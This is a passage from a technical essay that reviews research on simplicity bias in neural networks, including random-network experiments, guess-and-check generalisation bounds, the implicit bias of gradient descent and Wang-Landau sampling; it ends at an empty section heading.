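In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that simplicity bias depends on particular components of a neural network, which makes it relevant to design. They drew random weights for networks with two continuous inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and displayed the outputs as a greyscale image. A simple function gives a smooth image, while a complex one gives an image that resembles television static. They measured complexity by how much of the image consists of rapid variation, the order of the polynomials needed to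 reproduce it, and how well it compresses.

Networks with ReLU nodes almost always computed simple functions, however deep they were and however large their weights. One reason is that multiplying all the weights and constants of a ReLU layer by ten makes its outputs ten times larger but leaves their pattern the same. Larger weights do change the pattern when nodes apply a sine wave or tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1. With larger weights, the S-curve becomes nearly a step, and over many layers the functions become much more complex.

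Two other common components also favoured simplicity. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, letting information bypass the layer's nonlinear operation, and they kept complexity very low at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread, removed the effect of large weights. Gating, which multiplies a layer's values by one another, raised complexity. The number of nodes per layer made no difference.

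Teney and colleagues also built a network that favoured neither slow nor rapid variation. Each of its nodes computed a sine wave of fixed frequency, and the weights set only how much of each wave to include. With random weights, its output looked like static. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new cases. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions other networks whose node operations were designed to favour complex functions.

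### Weakening the bias

None of this proves that the bias makes networks generalise, since some other property of the same architectures might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by weakening the bias without changing the architecture. They used networks with seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of tanh nodes, and raised the spread of the random weights from 1 to 8. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks made no errors, using a variant of SGD that picks recently misclassified examples more often. They then tested the networks on the other 64 rows.

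When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the unseen rows. They usually learned functions more complex than the true one, while the networks with the stronger bias usually learned simpler ones. When the true function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the data did no better than chance, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorems.

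Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with a spread of 8, which weakened the bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to make most draws simple, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with a complexity of *K* bits grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The networks with a spread of 1 came close to this. If the probability falls only as 2⁻⁰·⁸ᴷ, functions of 100 bits are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of 50 bits, so nearly all draws are complex.

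The researchers tested this explanation further by making a learner discard every function above a chosen level of complexity, and the results supported it. Raising the limit beyond the complexity of the true function steadily increased a uniform learner's errors. It hardly affected the strongly biased networks, because they seldom reached functions more complex than the true one.

The experiment does not completely isolate the generator, because larger starting weights also change how gradient descent proceeds. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions quite well from the random draws and the data alone. Teney and colleagues also report that an architecture with a simplicity bias did not end at a complex solution even when gradient descent started from weights that computed a complex function. The architecture therefore seems to matter throughout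 training, not only at the start.

Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs and handwritten digits, where deeper tanh networks with larger starting weights made more errors on new images. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a related finding that in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the scale of the starting weights can influence whether the network learns a solution that generalises or one that memorises.

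### When the target is not simple

Some useful functions are complex, and a bias toward simplicity makes them harder to learn. Teney and colleagues gave networks lists of whole numbers and asked them to classify each list by the remainder when its sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The remainder cycles faster as the sum grows when the divisor is smaller. ReLU networks learned the version with 10, but on the other two they made no training errors and still failed on new lists. Some networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped operations solved all three versions after the researchers scaled up the inputs to these operations, which shifts the bias toward complexity. Others failed at every scale, so a bias toward the right level of complexity is not sufficient.

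Simplicity bias can also make a network learn the wrong feature. In another experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and a coloured band, and either was enough to predict the training labels. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate bias learned the digit best, and accuracy on the digit fell again as the bias shifted further towards complexity.

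*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) concludes that the bias toward simple functions is very effective on average but may limit networks on particular tasks. For example, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that when transformers learn yes/no functions from inputs containing random errors, this bias makes them fundamentally less able to learn some functions that a network with the opposite bias could learn in principle.

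### Untrained transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of symbols. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from all positions, an operation called attention. Teney and colleagues had an untrained GPT-2, an early transformer language model, generate 1,000 sequences of 100 symbols, with fresh random weights each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive, as Goldblum and colleagues had found earlier. Replacing the operation in the nodes with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in the smaller networks.

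Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a related result about functions that assign yes or no to strings of zeros and ones. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of positions where changing the symbol would change the answer. Parity, which is yes when the number of ones is even, has sensitivity *N* at every string of length *N*, because changing any symbol changes the answer. "Copy the first input" has sensitivity 1 at every string. Majority, which is yes when there are more ones than zeros, has sensitivity 0 at most strings, because a single change cannot reverse the result.

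The theorem concerns a transformer with *L* layers that represents each position with *D* numbers. If we draw its weights uniformly from a bounded region, then with probability 1, at least *N*^((*D* − 1)/(2*L*) − 5) strings of length *N* have sensitivity 0 for every sufficiently large *N*. With 12 layers and 768 numbers per position, the exponent is about 27. A uniformly random function has one such string on average, and about a 37% chance of having none.

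The main reason is the averaging. Each of the *N* symbols contributes only about 1/*N* to an average, so changing one barely alters the output. Layer normalisation can magnify a tiny change if the values it rescales are almost equal, but only a very small part of the weight space produces such values.

It follows that, for long enough strings, a random transformer has no chance of computing parity or "copy the first input", because neither function has any strings of sensitivity 0. Yet both functions have very short descriptions, so a learner that ranked functions by Kolmogorov complexity would favour them. Random transformers must therefore be biased towards a different kind of simplicity, closer to low sensitivity. This is consistent with the probability bound, which allows simple functions to be rare, but it means that "Occam's razor" describes the bias only loosely.

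The theorem does not specify how long the strings must be. In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, transformers learned "copy the first input" at moderate lengths, and they also learned majority but not parity. With all four ways of drawing the weights that the researchers tried, random transformers were even less sensitive than the theorem requires. A bias toward low sensitivity remained after training. The theorem also leaves out a small constant that programmers usually add to layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, once strings are long enough, every transformer of this kind gives the same answer to all strings of the same length, so the limit of very long strings is a poor guide to transformers in use.

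*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that each untrained transformer tends to produce its largest values in the same few places, whatever the input, and that those places depend on the random draw of its weights. After one pass of training on a large collection of web text, a model still resembled its own starting point slightly more than models from a different draw did.

### A generator that people designed

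In the three-input search, someone had deliberately given extra probability to eight simple functions. ReLU networks also favor simple functions, though nobody designed them to. According to Teney and colleagues, the usual explanation for ReLU's success is that it stops gradients from shrinking toward zero as they are backpropagated through many layers. They suggest that its bias toward simple functions also mattered, and that such components became popular through researchers' collective search for designs that work on real data. If so, ReLU resembles the half-wing in Stein and Lipton's example, which spread for one reason and proved useful for another.

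The constraints in "constrained random search" therefore include the architecture and the distribution of weights as well as the data. The data rule out functions that disagree with the examples, but in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues they leave 2⁶⁴ candidates, nearly all of them useless on new rows. The architecture and the distribution of weights make the useful ones likely. People chose both after decades of trying out designs, so much of the search's apparent success comes from earlier human selection. That selection also depended on gradient descent, because researchers kept the designs that worked well after gradient training. They would have dropped a design early if gradient descent could not train it, even if its random draws were ideal.

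The direct counts come from networks with seven inputs, and most of the architectural comparisons come from networks with two. For a network that labelled 1,000 photographs, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to approximate the probabilities by treating the network as infinitely wide. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had not thoroughly tested methods of adjusting the bias on large models, and finds limitations in the existing ways of measuring it.

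Mingard and colleagues aim to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one network does better than another. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training method introduces. There is already some evidence of such biases in smaller networks. Teney and colleagues found that width had no effect on complexity in their random networks. But *Deep lifts* (2026) cites a finding by Peleg and Hein that, in some settings, widening a network improves the results of SGD without improving those of randomly drawn networks that fit the same data.

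## Proofs about networks drawn at random from those that fit the data

A generator that favours simple functions still produces many wrong networks, which the training examples have to eliminate. Physicists and learning theorists have worked out how many examples this takes for a learner that repeatedly draws a network's weights at random until it gets a fitting network, meaning one that makes no errors on its training data. This procedure, now called guess-and-check, is random search in the strict sense.

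### Exhaustive learning and Gibbs learning

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, went through an entire collection of small networks whose weights could take only two values. For a simple yes/no problem, they calculated how the number of networks that fit the data fell as the training set grew, and how well those networks generalised on average. They showed that this average depends only on how accuracy is distributed across the collection before any learning.

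A network that is right on a fraction *g* of all cases gets *m* random examples all right with probability *gᵐ*. Suppose one network in 1,000 is perfect and the other 999 are right half the time. About one in 1,024 of the imperfect networks fits ten examples, so roughly half of the networks that fit are perfect, and a network picked at random from those that fit is right about 75% of the time. After 20 examples, 99.9% of the networks that still fit are perfect. Networks that are right 90% of the time are harder to eliminate, since 12% of them fit 20 examples.

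Physicists developed the same idea under the name of Gibbs learning. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a random process that ends in a Gibbs distribution, which physicists use to describe a system in contact with a heat source. A temperature sets how strongly errors lower a network's probability. At zero temperature, if some networks fit the data perfectly, learning is a random draw from those networks. *A multifractal phase-space analysis of perceptrons with biased patterns* explains that this was convenient for calculation because the draw shows how a typical fitting network performs, whatever method found it.

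Much of this work concerned the perceptron, a single node that answers yes or no. A "teacher" perceptron labels the examples and a "student" perceptron learns from them. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how each new example shrinks the set of students that fit the data by ruling out those that mislabel it. Accurate students are a tiny part of this set at first, because with many inputs a random student's weights are almost unrelated to the teacher's, so it is right about half the time. But examples eliminate inaccurate students much faster than accurate ones. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) describes the outcome as a competition between an entropy-like term (here, the number of students at each level of accuracy) and an energy-like term (the rate at which examples remove them).

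*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, turns the physicists' approach into a rigorous theory. Its bounds can be considerably tighter than those of the standard worst-case theory. The new theory also allows for phase transitions, in which accuracy jumps over a narrow range of training-set sizes, much as it does between 10 and 20 examples in the collection of 1,000 networks.

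### How many examples guess-and-check needs

Using these results requires knowing the accuracy of every network in the collection. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that needs only one number, the probability *p* that a single random network computes the target function, meaning that it gives the right answer on every case.

Guess-and-check draws its networks independently of the data, so we can treat the whole sequence of networks as fixed beforehand. A network that computes the target fits any training set, so the search never goes past the first such network, which appears after 1/*p* draws on average. Guess-and-check therefore in effect chooses from a list of about 1/*p* networks that does not depend on the data.

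A bad network on this list is unlikely to fit. If it is wrong on a fraction ε of cases or more, it passes *n* random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ε*n*). With 1/*p* networks on the list, the chance that any bad one passes is at most e^(−ε*n*)/*p*. This falls below a chosen level δ once *n* exceeds (ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/δ))/ε. The length of the list actually varies with luck, and the full proof allows for this with a slightly larger second term:

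*n* > (ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

If *p* is one in a billion, about 730 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 99% confidence. If *p* is one in a billion billion, the number rises only to about 1,150, although the search may take a billion times as many draws.

The bound also shows how much a biased generator can help. With seven yes/no inputs and a uniform generator, ln(1/*p*) is 88.7 for every target function. Guaranteeing an error below 10% then takes at least 887 examples, but there are only 128 different input rows, so the guarantee is worthless, as the no-free-lunch theorems lead us to expect. By contrast, in the distribution that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured for random networks, ln(1/*p*) is only about 11.4 for the thousandth most frequent function.

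A learner that always picked the most probable *function* that fits the data would have a similar guarantee. Picking the most probable *weights* would not work, because under a uniform distribution all weights are equally probable. The bias appears only when we add up the probabilities of all the weights that compute the same function.

Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the share of fitting networks that generalise badly. If *p* is one in a billion and there are 2,000 training examples, then for almost every training set, fewer than four in a million randomly drawn fitting networks have an error of 5% or more. Under its conditions, this result proves the volume hypothesis, the view that weights that generalise well take up most of the volume of weights that fit the data. A training method that generalised badly under these conditions would have to strongly favour the tiny share of fitting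 networks that generalise badly. The proof does not rule out such a bias in gradient descent. It also does not establish the claim about outcomes, because two learners can both avoid the bad networks and still reach different functions.

### Small networks inside large ones

The bound is useful only if *p* is not too small, which depends on how many settings of the weights compute the target function.

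Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs. Suppose each program is written as a string of 100 bits, and the computer ignores everything after an "end" marker. If a program needs only 20 bits, including the marker, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ different strings encode it, or about one in a million of all strings. Only one string encodes a program that needs all 100 bits. A short program is therefore much more probable than a long one, even though all strings are equally likely. If the language allowed only one string per program, all programs would be equally likely.

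In a neural network, nodes that have no effect on the output correspond to the ignored bits. Suppose that a small teacher network computes the target function, and the learner draws each weight of a larger student network from *Q* equally likely values, including zero. Both networks have 100 inputs and one layer of nodes between the inputs and the output, with 5 nodes in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. For simplicity, the nodes have no constants.

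The student computes the teacher's function if five of its nodes copy the teacher's 505 weights and the other 995 nodes have output weights of zero. These conditions fix 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights. The other 99,500 lead into the 995 disconnected nodes and can take any values. With *Q* = 16, at least 16⁹⁹⁵⁰⁰ settings of the student's weights compute the teacher's function, so *p* is at least 16⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. For an error below 5% with 99% confidence, the formula gives about 83,500 examples. A bound that counted all the student's weights would give 5.6 million.

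The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks, because each copied node must also give zero weight to the surplus nodes in the layer below. If every layer has 10 nodes in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, this fixes about 10,000 weights per layer. But a small change in the architecture can make the guarantee much stronger. Some designs, including common forms of normalisation, give each node an extra weight that multiplies its total. Setting this weight and the node's constant to zero switches the node off, so only 2,100 weights per layer have to take particular values.

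All of this assumes that a small teacher exists. Nobody knows whether one does for real data, since no network has reached zero error on new cases even for images of handwritten digits. Buzaglo and colleagues instead calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their formula to give the error rates of two standard image networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet18, which has an error of 30%, the teacher would have to be an eighth as wide as the network, with about 241,000 weights. For ResNet50, which has an error of 25%, it would have to be a twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 weights.

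The assumption is plausible, because networks of this size can compute complicated functions, but it is very hard to check. Narrow networks are much harder to fit to data by gradient training, so a teacher could exist even if training failed to find it. The proof also depends heavily on this assumption, which amounts to supposing that the data follow a pattern the generator is relatively likely to produce.

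### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument fails when weights can take any value in a range, because the probability of drawing the teacher's exact weights is then zero. *Deep lifts*, by Sunil Madhow and Yu-Xiang Wang, extends the result to ReLU networks of any depth with continuous weights. The learner draws every weight uniformly between −*M* and *M*, and a network fits if its outputs are within a small tolerance, such as a millionth, of the correct values. With high probability, the fraction of new cases on which a random fitting network misses by more than the tolerance is then at most about

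*w* *d* *W* *D* / *n*.

Here *W* is the width of the large network (its number of nodes per layer) and *D* is its depth (its number of layers). The small network that computes the target has width *w* and depth *d*, and *n* is the number of examples. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the number of inputs and outputs.

The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. One is the volume of large networks that imitate the small one. In each layer of such a network, *w* nodes carry out the small network's calculation, with weights close to the originals. The other nodes have constants so negative that ReLU turns their totals into zero, so the weights on connections out of them can take any value between −*M* and *M*. The weights on connections into them from the *w* working nodes must be small, to keep the totals negative. About *wW* weights per layer,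 or *wWD* altogether, therefore have to lie in narrow intervals.

The other volume is that of the bad networks that happen to fit the data. A network that is wrong on a fraction *t* of cases fits *n* examples with probability at most e^(−*tn*), so this volume shrinks exponentially with *n*. Once *tn* is larger than *wWD* · log(1/interval width), the imitating networks take up far more space than the bad ones. The factor *d* comes from that logarithm, because small changes in the weights can grow from layer to layer, and the intervals may therefore have to narrow exponentially as the small network gets deeper. Some deep networks are more stable, and Madhow and Wang obtain a better rate for them.

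For example, if *w* is 5, *d* is 3, *W* is 1,000 and *D* is 20, then *wdWD* is 300,000, while the large network has more than 19 million weights. The guarantee becomes informative when there are well over 300,000 examples, and the logarithms and the constant raise this threshold further. Madhow and Wang also apply their method to Barron functions, which are averages over infinitely many ReLU nodes. For a suitable depth and noiseless data, their guarantee matches the best proven rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

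Madhow and Wang also consider an adversary who sees the inputs and changes *m* of the *n* labels by a limited amount. The learner still accepts only networks that fit every label, including the wrong ones, and the rate becomes *W*(*wD* + *m*)*d*/*n*. In the proof, they attach a narrow spike to the small network's output at each corrupted example. The resulting network fits all the labels and is wrong only very close to the corrupted points, and many settings of the large network's weights imitate it too. The randomly drawn network need not contain any spikes.

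So forcing a network to fit some wrong labels does not necessarily ruin it, but the guarantee is weak. If 1% of the labels are wrong and *W* is 1,000, the bound on the error rate is above 10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only when the share of wrong labels is well below 1 in *Wd*, or about 1 in 3,000 with the numbers above. When a constant share of the labels is wrong, the result also requires a depth that grows with the number of examples.

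### Guess-and-check in matrix factorisation

The guarantees in both papers become weaker as the large network gets wider. This could be an artefact of the proofs, since an upper bound on the error may be far above the true error. But Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that width does harm guess-and-check in at least one simple setting.

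Researchers use matrix factorisation as a test case because its mathematics is manageable. The task is to reconstruct a matrix, or table of numbers, from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. The true matrix has low rank, which means that its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. The learner represents its answer as a product of several matrices of adjustable weights. This product is a neural network without nonlinear operations, and its depth is the number of matrices multiplied.

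Alexander and colleagues proved that as the width grows at a fixed depth, guess-and-check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so by an argument like the central limit theorem, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers when the network is very wide. The measurements then fix some combinations of the entries but give no information about the others, as with the uniform generator in the three-input search. For Gaussian weights, the advantage over chance shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The theorem also covers nodes that apply tanh or sine.

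Gradient descent does not fail in this way for products of two matrices, provided the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. An earlier theorem shows that, in this setting, gradient descent from very small random weights recovers the true matrix almost exactly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues, who cite this theorem, believe the two theorems together give the first formal proof that guess-and-check can generalise worse than gradient descent.

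They also ran both methods on 5-by-5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, which leaves ten independent combinations of the 25 entries unmeasured. As the width increased, the error of guess-and-check on the unmeasured combinations rose to the level of chance. Gradient descent did well at every width.

Depth has the opposite effect. When Alexander and colleagues multiplied more matrices together and rescaled the product to a fixed size, the chance that a random fitting solution generalised badly fell at least as fast as 1/depth. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest, so it is close to rank one. The generator therefore strongly favours the right kind of answer, and guess-and-check can find it without using the gradient. In experiments up to depth ten, the results of guess-and-check approached those of gradient descent.

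These theorems do not contradict the bounds for networks with a small teacher, because those bounds require more examples as the width grows, while here the number of measurements stays fixed. The theorem on width assumes a fixed limit on how closely the product must match the measurements, so guess-and-check might still generalise at any given width if the required match were close enough. The theorem also does not cover ReLU. The theorem on depth is narrower still, since it applies only when the nodes have no nonlinear operation and the true matrix has rank one.

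### The implicit bias of gradient descent

Gradient descent succeeds on wide products because, of all the solutions that fit, it tends to reach a particular kind. This tendency is called its implicit bias because the measure of error contains no term for it. For example, a model with two weights might have one training case, with inputs 1 and 2 and a correct answer of 5. Every pair of weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 fits, including (5, 0) and (−3, 4). If both weights start at zero, the slope of the error for the second is always twice the slope for the first. The weights therefore move along a straight line and, with small steps, end at (1, 2), the fitting pair closest to the starting point. A pair drawn at random from those that fit need not be this one.

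*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the cases that theorists have solved. The best known is a single node that separates yes examples from no examples with a straight boundary. If one such boundary exists, there are usually infinitely many. With the logistic loss, a common measure of error for yes/no tasks, an example's contribution shrinks roughly exponentially as its total moves further to the correct side. The examples nearest the boundary therefore soon account for almost all the remaining loss, and each step mostly moves the boundary away from them. Soudry and colleagues proved that the boundary approaches the one with the maximum margin, whose nearest examples are as far away as possible. Standard theorems show that boundaries with a large margin generalise well. The boundary approaches this limit extremely slowly, at a distance that shrinks like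 one over the logarithm of the number of steps, but the margin can be large enough for good generalisation much earlier.

In matrix factorisation, the bias is toward low rank. The gradient for each matrix in a product contains the other matrices as factors, so all the weights change slowly at first when they are tiny. The strongest pattern in the measurements grows first, while the weaker ones stay close to zero. Vardi reports evidence that gradient descent from extremely small weights is equivalent to a simple procedure that adds rank only as needed. Theorists first conjectured that the bias minimises a particular measure of a matrix's size, but others disproved this, and nobody has found an exact formula for the bias.

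The claim about the source of success does not count the rule for changing the weights as a constraint. In wide matrix factorisation, that rule improves accuracy as well as speed, so the claim is false there. Small weights alone do not give guess-and-check the same bias toward low rank, because the theorem on width holds for Gaussian weights of any fixed spread, however small. The gradient steps are therefore needed even if, as a defender could reply, the bias also depends on small starting weights, which are a constraint.

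It is uncertain how far this carries over to practical networks. Theorists have proved that training tends toward large margins for many networks with ReLU nodes, but not that it reaches the maximum margin. Vardi describes the bias in networks with residual connections as poorly understood. Even for a single ReLU node trained on squared error, no formula that ranks solutions by their weights can describe the bias exactly.

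### How many draws the proofs allow

The proofs bound the number of examples the learner needs, which grows with ln(1/*p*), but the number of draws can be as large as 1/*p*. For the student with 1,000 nodes, about 83,500 examples are enough, but the same calculation allows an average of up to 10¹⁸⁰⁶ draws. The true average could be smaller because the search stops at the first network that fits, but the proofs do not estimate how much smaller. Madhow and Wang call the learner infeasible and study it to isolate the part of generalisation that comes from the architecture.

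According to Buzaglo and colleagues, guess-and-check experiments on neural networks become impossible beyond a few dozen training examples. The physicists who simulated Gibbs learning also had to avoid independent draws. *A multifractal phase-space analysis of perceptrons with biased patterns* lists methods such as a random walk among the fitting students, and adds one that corrects the student's mistakes while making random changes. Alexander and colleagues had the same problem with matrices of only 25 entries. They wanted to include ReLU in their comparison, but it set so many entries to zero that guess-and-check needed too many draws to find a single fitting solution.

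## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

To test the claim about outcomes, researchers need to compare trained networks with a sample of random networks that fit the data. Finding these by guess-and-check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen training examples. They have dealt with this in different ways and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they used different standards for what counts as fitting the data.

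### How often training reaches each function

To test the claim about outcomes, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often gradient descent and random sampling produce each function. In their main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 ReLU nodes learned to separate even from odd digits in 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained it a million times from fresh random weights and stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors. They counted two trained networks as computing the same function if their answers agreed on all of 100 other images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

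They also needed the frequency of each function among random networks that fit the same 10,000 images, which statisticians call a Bayesian posterior. No computer could draw such networks directly, so the researchers treated the network as infinitely wide. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a distribution called a Gaussian process. Given the outputs on the training images, a formula gives the probabilities of the outputs on new images. The researchers drew a million samples from this distribution.

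The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of both samples, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the 100 images on average, and the random draws 1.61%. By comparison, more than half of the 10³⁰ possible functions get between 47 and 53 of the images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong.

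The researchers found similar agreement when they used photographs of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and when they trained with several variants of SGD. On the ionosphere data, the trained networks made slightly fewer errors than the random draws (4.59% against 5.41%). When they added a standard component to an image network, the most probable function with a single error became more frequent among both the trained networks and the random draws. They concluded that the bias present before training explains most of the generalisation, and that the training method adds smaller, "second order" differences.

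Their paper also shows why equal accuracy is weak evidence for the claim. The neural tangent kernel approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Samples from it had an average error of 1.69%, between those of the other two methods. Yet about a third of the SGD runs produced functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel.

The agreement between SGD and the random draws is less surprising than it might seem with 10³⁰ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. One can therefore estimate the frequency of any function from 100 numbers, the chances of getting each image wrong. In effect, they found that the two methods have trouble with the same images.

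In the main experiment, the researchers turned the labels into target values of 1 and −1 and conditioned the Gaussian process on those values, so a random network whose outputs had the right signs but were far from the targets counted for very little. They also ran a version that required only the right signs. This version needed a further approximation, and they could only use it to calculate the probabilities of given functions, such as those that training had found, instead of sampling random networks. The correlation was still strong but less exact.

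### Guess-and-check with up to 32 images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, sampled networks at random. They used a version of LeNet, an image network from the 1990s, with more than 10,000 weights. They first showed that this network could classify all its training images correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Gradient training does not normally produce networks that fail in this way. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that such networks are so rare that almost any training method would miss them. Many researchers had instead attributed their absence to SGD's implicit bias.

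Chiang and colleagues ran guess-and-check on 2 to 32 images from two classes of either MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's and concluded that generalisation does not need the implicit bias of gradient descent.

This conclusion depends on how Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks. If a ReLU network's answers are already correct, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing those answers. They therefore rescaled every layer to a standard size before calculating the loss, and compared SGD with guess-and-check only among networks with similar losses. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without this grouping, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses.

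This concession matters more to the claim about outcomes than the headline result does. The claim compares all trained networks with all randomly drawn networks that fit the training data. If training usually reaches low losses that random draws seldom reach, comparing the two groups at equal loss removes a difference that would count against the claim.

Chiang and colleagues also ran ten-class tests with 100 to 1,000 examples, where guess-and-check is impossible. They used two other search methods instead. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes near the best network found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. The researchers say these tests do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because both methods build on partial successes instead of sampling at random from the networks that fit the training data. The tests do show that a search can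 find networks that generalise without having to calculate a gradient.

### Better starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie between SGD and guess-and-check to a poor choice of starting weights. They used SGD to train 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and guess-and-check to find 2,000 random networks that fit the same images. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, it averaged 83.6% accuracy, and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With starting weights scaled to the size of each layer, which is standard practice, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, less than a quarter of the errors guess-and-check made. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not change its answers.

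Large starting weights hinder SGD because they produce large outputs. If an image's output is on the correct side by an amount *m*, the slope of its logistic loss is 1/(1 + e*ᵐ*). This is about 0.27 when *m* is 1 but 0.000045 when *m* is 10. With large weights, training therefore almost stops once every image is on the correct side, even if the boundary passes close to some of them. With smaller weights, training continues toward a larger margin.

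The earlier study had also reported that wider random networks generalise better at equal loss. Peleg and Hein showed that this finding depends on how the loss is rescaled. The original rescaling used the size of the weights, which is only loosely related to the distance between an image and the decision boundary, and this relation changes with width. They instead divided the network's output by the steepest rate at which it changed as the image changed, which gives an estimate of that distance. At equal loss by this measure, wider random networks generalised worse.

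Since the result could go either way, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy. Widening the network improved SGD on LeNet, on a network of ordinary layers and on a small residual network, but hardly affected guess-and-check. Width also did not change the probability that a random network fit the data. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse, and made SGD either worse or no better. They therefore attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture. In the theorem about products of matrices, depth helped guess-and-check, but those networks had no nonlinear operations.

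In another experiment, SGD started from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already made no training errors. Further training improved accuracy on new images in almost every case, and the networks became about as accurate as those trained from ordinary starting weights. SGD therefore continues to move away from typical fitting networks even after it has corrected every training error. In this setting, the claim about outcomes is false, and the networks that generalise best occupy only a small part of the space of fitting networks.

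The experiments were extremely small, however, because guess-and-check takes so much computation. They used only two classes and at most 32 digits or 24 photographs. Sixteen labels exclude few functions, so the networks that fit them can differ greatly. The 10,000 images that Mingard and colleagues used leave much less room for differences.

### The Wang-Landau method

Physicists face a similar problem when they want to know how many arrangements of a material have a certain energy, if those arrangements are too rare to find by chance. Wang and Landau published a method for this in 2001. To apply it to networks, suppose that every weight is either 1 or −1, so that a network with *N* weights has 2*ᴺ* possible settings. Let *g*(*A*, *Q*) be the number of settings that get *A* training examples and *Q* test examples right. The method estimates *g* with a random walk through the settings:

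1. Start at any setting. Set the estimate of *g* to 1 for every pair (*A*, *Q*), and set a factor *f* to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few weights at random, and count how many training and test examples the new setting gets right. Call these numbers *A*′ and *Q*′.
3. Move to the new setting with probability *g*(*A*, *Q*)/*g*(*A*′, *Q*′), or with certainty if this ratio is 1 or more. Otherwise, stay at the old setting.
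4. Multiply the estimate of *g* for the current pair by *f*, and record a visit to that pair.
5. When all the pairs have had nearly the same number of visits, reset the visit counts, replace *f* with its square root, and continue from step 2. Stop when *f* is almost exactly 1.

If one pair has 1,000 times as many settings as another, a walk that accepted every move would visit the first about 1,000 times as often. But each visit to a pair raises that pair's estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return. The visits even out only when the two estimates reach the true ratio of 1,000 to 1. Large values of *f* produce a rough estimate quickly, and smaller values refine it.

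The estimates for settings with no training errors then show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit the training data, without drawing any of those networks by chance. The method uses the correct answers to the test examples, so it can serve as a measurement tool but not as a way of learning.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the method to a small network that classifies points arranged in spirals. Most parameter settings that gave no training errors also gave very high test accuracy, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

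### The high-entropy advantage

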